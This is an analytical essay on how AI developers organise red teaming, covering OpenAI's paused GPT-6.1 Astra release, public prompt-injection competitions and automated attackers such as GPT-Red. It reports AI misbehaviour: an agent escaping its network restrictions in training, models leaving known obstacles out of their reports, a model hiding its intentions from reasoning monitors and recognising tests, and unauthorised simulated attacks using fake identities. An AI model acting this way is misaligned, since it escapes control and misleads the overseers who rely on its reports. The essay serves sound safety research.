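Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", though it had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a reduction in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, since a model that doesn't give up easily may also be less willing to stop and ask. Jain told the Journal that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves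 next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The available evidence suggests that the company found the problem, reported it to people who had the authority to stop the launch, and acted on it. The decision had a commercial cost. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that it came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some customers said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to suspect a publicity stunt, but he points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

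The circumstances may have made the decision easier. On 20 September, an agent based on a different OpenAI model had got round its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. It then suspended training and much other work with its most capable models. This meant OpenAI probably couldn't have repaired GPT-6.1 Astra in time for October, so in practice it may have had to either release the model with known faults or drop it.

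Outsiders also can't tell who made the decision. Jain explained the decision, but it is unclear from the reports whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, whether the chief executive had to be persuaded, or whether the board took part. The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weak evidence about which of the four powers the testers had.

### What OpenAI released instead

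OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the Journal's report. It had planned to release the earlier version in October, so customers got their update between 17 and 47 days late. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model does better than GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks of professional and scientific work, at lower prices, so the delay did not leave the company with an obviously weaker product.

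It is harder to say whether the new model fixed the faults that had stopped the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the company's summary of its results, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

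This is close to one of the reasons OpenAI gave for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, which also reported poorly on what it had done. OpenAI evidently judged the remaining problem acceptable in November. The quoted summary compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. Readers would need all three models' results on the same tests, and the score OpenAI required, to judge how strict its standard was.

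The company also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from software that monitors its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so Mowshowitz argues that the model's alignment could have declined even though its scores on the alignment tests were similar. That is plausible, but the quoted results aren't enough to determine how large the effect is.

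OpenAI tightened access too. At launch, it planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group.

Internal and outside tests can also give different impressions of the same model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Its attacks included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The tests differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but weak tests would make OpenAI's bar for a release less reliable.

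### The argument over a veto

The case against giving a red team a veto is that testers study what could go wrong, and nobody asks them to estimate how many people a product would help. If the email assistant would save a million users ten minutes a day but might leak a few files, the red team would know about the leaks but have little reason to consider the time saved. GPT-6.1 Astra posed a similar choice between persistence and caution. A team that looked only at unauthorised actions might always prefer the less persistent model, even if customers found it useless.

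Executives are accountable to the board, regulators and customers for both the harm a product does and the consequences of withholding it. If testers make the final decision, an executive can blame them for a bad release or a late one. Giving several teams a veto would also hold up more acceptable products. If five teams could each block a launch, and each wrongly blocked 5% of acceptable products independently of the others, about 23% of acceptable products would be held up.

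One reply is that a red team doesn't have to weigh benefits if it decides only a narrow question. Microsoft's limit on a frontier model's risk, for example, applies regardless of the model's benefits. Executives set that limit in advance, and a red team could make the final decision on whether a model meets it. This works best when the limit is clear. If the standard is as loose as "meaningful" help, deciding on a borderline model would again involve judging how much risk to accept.

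Another reply is that executives don't weigh costs and benefits impartially either, because their company earns the revenue from a launch while strangers may bear much of the harm. Jackson argues that OpenAI probably made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should be making it, because competitors will be tempted to take advantage of any delay. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. His argument is a reason not to leave the decision to executives, but it isn't a reason to give it to an internal red team, whose members work for the same company and may own its shares.

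The accountability argument is strong against an absolute veto but much weaker against one that executives can override. Suppose the red team can hold a launch for ten working days. The chief executive can lift the hold at any time, but only by signing a statement that describes the finding and gives reasons for accepting the risk, with a copy to the board. The executive still makes the decision and can consider benefits that the testers know nothing about, but ignoring the testers now takes a deliberate act that others can examine later.

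A hold of this kind would have suited the GPT-4o case, because the testers needed time to identify their concern more than they needed to win an argument. It would also reduce the developers' incentive to hide information from testers. In the earlier example, the developers would do better to tell the testers about the feature, because with a 40% risk of a two-week hold they would lose 0.8 weeks on average, compared with one week if they kept quiet.

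Its weakness is that a determined chief executive could sign an override for every launch. The board would have to read the statements and be willing to act on them. It would have no statement to read or act on if the product reached users before anyone asked for approval, as reportedly happened in India.

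## One central team or many distributed testers

A company can give red teaming to one specialist unit, leave it to its product teams, or offer outsiders prizes for finding flaws. Large developers do some of each, so calling a company's testing "centralised" means little unless the company says which part is centralised.

### Attackers, methods and results

A company can concentrate or spread out three separate things: the people who attack, the choice of methods, and the collection of results.

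Suppose the email assistant's maker has product teams in ten countries. Each team could attack the assistant in its own language, follow one procedure written at head office, and file its findings in a single database. The attackers would be distributed, but the methods and results would be central. Alternatively, one central team could attack every product and send each report only to the product team concerned. The attackers and methods would be central but the results scattered, so a flaw shared by five products might go unnoticed.

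Existing programmes combine the three in different ways. Microsoft's product teams do most of their own testing, but they use shared tools, and Microsoft measures a growing range of risks on a central testing platform. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions that anyone can enter, but it writes the scenarios with its partners and keeps the data. Microsoft also makes gifts to universities and leaves nearly everything to the researchers, who choose their own subjects and owe the company no results.

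| Arrangement | Who attacks | Who sets the methods | Who collects the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation by Microsoft's AI Red Team | One specialist team | The same team | The same team, which reports to the product team |
| Routine testing at Microsoft | Many product teams | Largely central staff, through shared rules and tools | Product teams, with some measurements on a central platform |
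| Gray Swan competition | Hundreds or thousands of entrants | Gray Swan and its partners | Gray Swan, which shares data with developers and government institutes |
| Microsoft's university gifts | 18 laboratories | Each laboratory | Each laboratory |

Collecting results centrally is probably the easiest of the three to justify. It takes no work away from the people who know a product, and when testers find a flaw in one product, the company can check all the others for it.

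### The case for one team

Expert attackers are scarce, even in a large crowd. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents with prompt injections. A few skilled entrants had a disproportionate effect on the results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records that 4,508 people entered another competition in November 2026, and only 1,179 of them (26%) made an attack work.

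A company that sends its 12 best testers to 12 product teams loses the chance to combine their skills. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, needed expertise in both conventional security and AI. But if the company keeps its experts together, product teams have to wait for them. The company may also struggle to identify its best attackers without letting many people try.

One team can apply the same standard to every product. If ten teams rate their own findings, one may call a flaw critical that another calls minor. Even success rates can be hard to compare. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, entrants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and two teams could honestly report either figure. *Comparison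 requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of safety.

A company can solve much of this problem with a single written standard, without moving any testers. But if that standard leaves out a kind of harm, no product will be tested for it.

An attack found on one product can work on others. In the same competition, one attack template worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A tester who had seen it fool a shopping agent would try it on the email assistant. Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks written for Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company with many products should therefore collect the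 attacks that beat its best-defended product and try them on all the others.

That requires a shared collection of attacks, but not necessarily a shared team. However, a written report may leave out what the tester learned from failed attempts, which a central team can use when testing the next product.

The last argument for a central team is secrecy. A good finding includes the steps to reproduce an attack, so a company has reason to limit who sees it. The competition's organisers gave each developer only the attacks on its own models and on models anyone can download. They published 95 attacks on one downloadable model, none of which had worked on a closed model. But a central store of working attacks would be valuable to a thief. Secrecy also keeps other defenders from learning about a flaw they may share, so Longpre and colleagues want infrastructure for passing reports between companies.

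### The case for many testers

People who know how customers use a product can recognise harms that a general attacker would overlook. In one competition scenario, an assistant checked a user's inbox for urgent messages. The attacker had to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A tester looking for leaked files might not think of this attack, but anyone who handles contracts would see how expensive it could be. A central team can get some of this knowledge by asking users and product teams what they fear most, provided it asks before choosing its attacks.

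Language is a stronger reason to spread the work. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is still limited to English and that most employees who red team know little about linguistics, other cultures or law. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the mismatch between the people a test was written for and the people who will use the system. It compares the problem to the exclusion of women from medical trials, which meant that a drug could pass every trial and still be unsafe for them.

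A fluent speaker may know nothing about attacking AI, so recruiting people who speak more languages isn't enough. The company also needs someone who can judge the answers in those languages. If a tester reports a threat in Amharic, the staff who rate findings may not understand why it matters if they can't read it.

Many teams can also work at the same time. If six products are ready on the same day and a central team needs two weeks for each, the last product waits 12 weeks for its results. Six separate teams would finish in two weeks. But they might report the same flaw six times, and somebody would have to compare the reports.

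Finally, different people try different attacks. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies in the competition and ranked them separately for tool-using agents, coding agents and agents that operate a computer screen. Only one strategy appeared in the top three for more than one kind of agent. This suggests that a team experienced with one kind may not know the best way to attack another. However, a large crowd can also repeat the same well-known trick thousands of times, so the value of extra testers depends on whether they find different flaws.

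### What a second team adds

Suppose the email assistant has 100 flaws and each of two teams finds 60. If whether one team misses a flaw is independent of whether the other does, the second team finds 60% of the 40 that the first missed, or 24 more, for a total of 84. If both teams miss the same 40, the company has paid for a second team that found nothing new.

Most real cases probably fall in between. For example, 20 of the 100 flaws might appear only in Turkish, which none of the testers speak. Each team still finds 60 flaws, but that is 75% of the 80 it can find.

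| Number of teams | Flaws found if misses are independent | Flaws found if all teams miss the 20 Turkish ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 84 | 75 |
| 3 | 94 | 79 |
| 4 | 97 | 80 |

When the teams share a blind spot, the third and fourth teams together add fewer than five flaws. A single Turkish speaker who found five of the hidden flaws would be more useful than those two teams combined.

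The company should also ask how many more flaws the first team would find with more time. If a second month would raise its total from 60 to 70, hiring another team is better in both columns of the table. But if the second team would miss exactly the same flaws as the first, the extra month is better.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

A company doesn't know how many flaws its product has, but it can estimate the number with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more fish and see what share have marks.

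Two red teams can do the same if they test the same version separately. Suppose the central team finds 30 flaws, the product team finds 24, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. The product team found 12 of the central team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 24 findings imply a total of 60:

30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 42 different flaws (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 remain unseen. The estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold, because how many flaws both teams find depends partly on luck. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 42 to 75 flaws in total.

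Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the product has 20 more flaws that neither team could have found, none of the three counts changes. The estimate is still 60, but the product has 80 flaws, and 38 of them are unseen.

The same error occurs when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a product has 50 easy flaws, of which each team finds 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each team finds 20%. Each team finds 50 in total. On average, they share 34 findings (32 easy and 2 hard) and find 66 different flaws between them. The formula gives a total of about 74, which suggests that only eight flaws remain, when 34 do. Because both teams found most of the easy flaws, they appear to have found nearly everything.

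The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests in English and the other in Turkish, their lists will have little in common even if each is thorough. The overlap will also look too small if the people comparing the lists count two wordings of one attack as separate flaws. When both teams have tested the same areas and someone has matched their findings carefully, the company should treat the estimate as a probable minimum. It can make the calculation only if somebody collects both lists.

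### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Teams that never speak to each other could still miss the same things. A well-known experiment in software engineering tested a similar idea. Some designers of critical systems run several versions of a program, each written by different programmers, and accept the answer that most versions give. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and a disagreement between them signaled a fault. These designs work best if the programs fail on different inputs.

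In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

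Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if programs with those individual failure rates had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of the same ones. The California program failed less than 0.1% of all tests, so fewer than one joint failure would be expected by chance.

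About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding made their programs give wrong answers in borderline cases. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

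Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written at NASA, Butler and Finelli also called the assumption of independence problematic.

The students were writing software rather than attacking it, and most had little professional experience, so the factor of ten is not a reliable estimate for red teams. But the experiment is good evidence that people who work separately can make the same mistakes. Two red teams that learned from the same public examples may well miss the same attacks. A company that wants different findings should therefore choose testers with different knowledge and methods, rather than rely on separate offices alone.

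### Competitions, bounties and university networks

Public competitions recruit far more varied attackers than a company could employ. The following table compares five of them.

| Event | Attackers | Targets | Before release? | What happened to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | About 2,200 | Eight language models | Not tied to a release | The organisers published an analysis in 2024 |
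| Anthropic's classifiers, February 2025 | 339 | Prototype filters | Yes | Anthropic could use them to improve the filters |
| Gray Swan, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 models in 44 scenarios | Yes, for several models | 4,700 attacks became a benchmark |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 13 models in 41 scenarios | No model described as unreleased | Developers received attacks on their own models, and two government institutes received everything |
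| Gray Swan, November 2026 | 4,508 | 26 models | Not stated | Gray Swan published success rates |

At an exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, each visitor had 50 minutes to attack models whose makers' names were hidden. According to Majumdar and colleagues, it was the largest AI red teaming exercise at the time. It introduced many people to red teaming, but 50 minutes is little time to study a model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites critics who drew on the event to argue that red teaming can't adequately assess harms that arise when people use AI in society.

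Anthropic ran a narrower test. It challenged the public to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons despite its classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic reported that people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying and that four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The public therefore found a serious weakness before Anthropic put classifiers of this kind into use with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

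Gray Swan's competition in the spring of 2025 tested AI agents that could use simulated tools. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers released new scenarios in four weekly waves and offered $171,800 in prizes. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and leading developers. An AI system judged each submission first, and experts from the British and American institutes settled appeals. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 succeeded, including some against every model.

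On average, attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, while those hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time. Products like the email assistant are exposed to the second kind. The organisers planned to keep their benchmark's leaderboard private, much as Google's testers withheld their prompts.

The competition in late 2025 focused on hidden instructions. To win, an entrant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, the American institute, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

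These rates don't show how often criminals would succeed. Entrants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real scammer would usually have to guess both. But entrants had only one message to hijack the agent, while a scammer could build up an attack over several.

Gray Swan sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits commercially when competitions show that models are easy to attack. Developers help pay for the competitions, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper on the late 2025 round. Two government institutes were involved, which makes the results more credible than a company's report on its own model, but nobody appears to have repeated a competition independently.

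Testing of this kind has become much more frequent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds of testing on hidden instructions between January and August 2026. Reflection also helped pay for a three-week public bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting flaws in agents already in commercial use. In October, Gray Swan announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes (*Latest News*).

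A competition spreads the attacks across many testers, but the organisers still decide what counts as harm. For example, a thousand entrants may find many ways to make the assistant hide an email, but they can't win a prize for showing that it gives bad advice to a grieving user unless someone has written that scenario.

University networks can leave that choice to the researchers. Microsoft calls its network the External Red Team Alliance and says the gifts are unrestricted because it doesn't want to steer research towards its products. Some of the laboratories are studying attacks on AI systems, and others are studying how AI could help defenders. Researchers with this freedom could find risks that Microsoft's staff haven't considered, but no laboratory has to test a product before launch. Microsoft's announcement doesn't include any findings or the amount of money it gave. The outside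 specialists Microsoft is recruiting for the red team's own operations seem more likely to affect a particular release.

### How automated attackers change the balance

Software can attack many products at once, which weakens the argument that products must wait for a central team. The most powerful published example is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained for internal use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the training method, self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train against each other.

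OpenAI gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making an agent leak simulated private data, and lets it change one thing the agent will read, such as a search result. GPT-Red tries an attack and uses the agent's response to revise it before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the attack works and follows the rules. The defending model earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

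OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's late 2025 competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers. GPT-Red also manipulated a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

The gap between 84% and 13% probably overstates the difference in ability. The human figure appears to come from the original competition, where GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model. The human testers also divided their time among many models, while GPT-Red could work repeatedly on one. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders can't repeat it.

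GPT-Red's discoveries also overlap with those of human testers. OpenAI says an early version found a "novel class" of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. But entrants in Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition had already used faked reasoning successfully, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported that July. GPT-Red may have found new variations, and OpenAI made good use of them, reducing the success rate of these attacks from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI would overestimate how much the automation added if it counted every successful attack by GPT-Red as something people had missed.

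A central team is better placed to run an attacker like GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained it with as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, which is more than most product teams could obtain. It would also be dangerous if malicious people could use it, so OpenAI has a good reason to limit access.

Tools that are easier to use favour distribution, because they let engineers with little experience run attacks that once needed a specialist. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that takes instructions in ordinary language. In a test by its own developers, it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85%. It classified 232 findings as critical. An expert who spent half an hour checking each one would need 116 hours, or about three working weeks. Teams would therefore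 be short of experts to judge the results rather than to run the attacks.

Automation can also give every team the same blind spot. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compares AI models that repeatedly tried to break into the same computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded completely in 85% of its runs, but it never reused a password from one service to enter another. GPT-4o-mini succeeded completely in 56%, but took a different route in 98 of its 100 runs. A company that judged them only by success rate would give every product team Gemini Flash-Lite, and all the teams could miss attacks that depend on reused passwords. Both models are old by late 2026, so the percentages matter less than the distinction between reliability and variety.

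Running two different attackers would help, and the company could apply capture–recapture to their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. The estimate might still be too low, because models trained on similar text may share weaknesses, as the students' programs did.

People still need to decide what the software should look for. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* accepts that automated attackers beat humans on several benchmarks, finding more flaws at lower cost. But the harms that benchmarks leave out tend to involve languages other than English and countries outside the West. OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people on Gray Swan scenarios that were fixed in advance, so the comparison measured how well each could reach a goal someone else had chosen.

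People may also still help with the attack itself. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses three hacking challenges. In the hardest and most realistic one, a team of a person and AI got further than any team of AI agents working alone, solving the whole first part. The agents correctly identified the target's main features, but many failed to act on what they had found. Some also lacked the administrator rights needed for certain tools, so the result partly reflects the test conditions.
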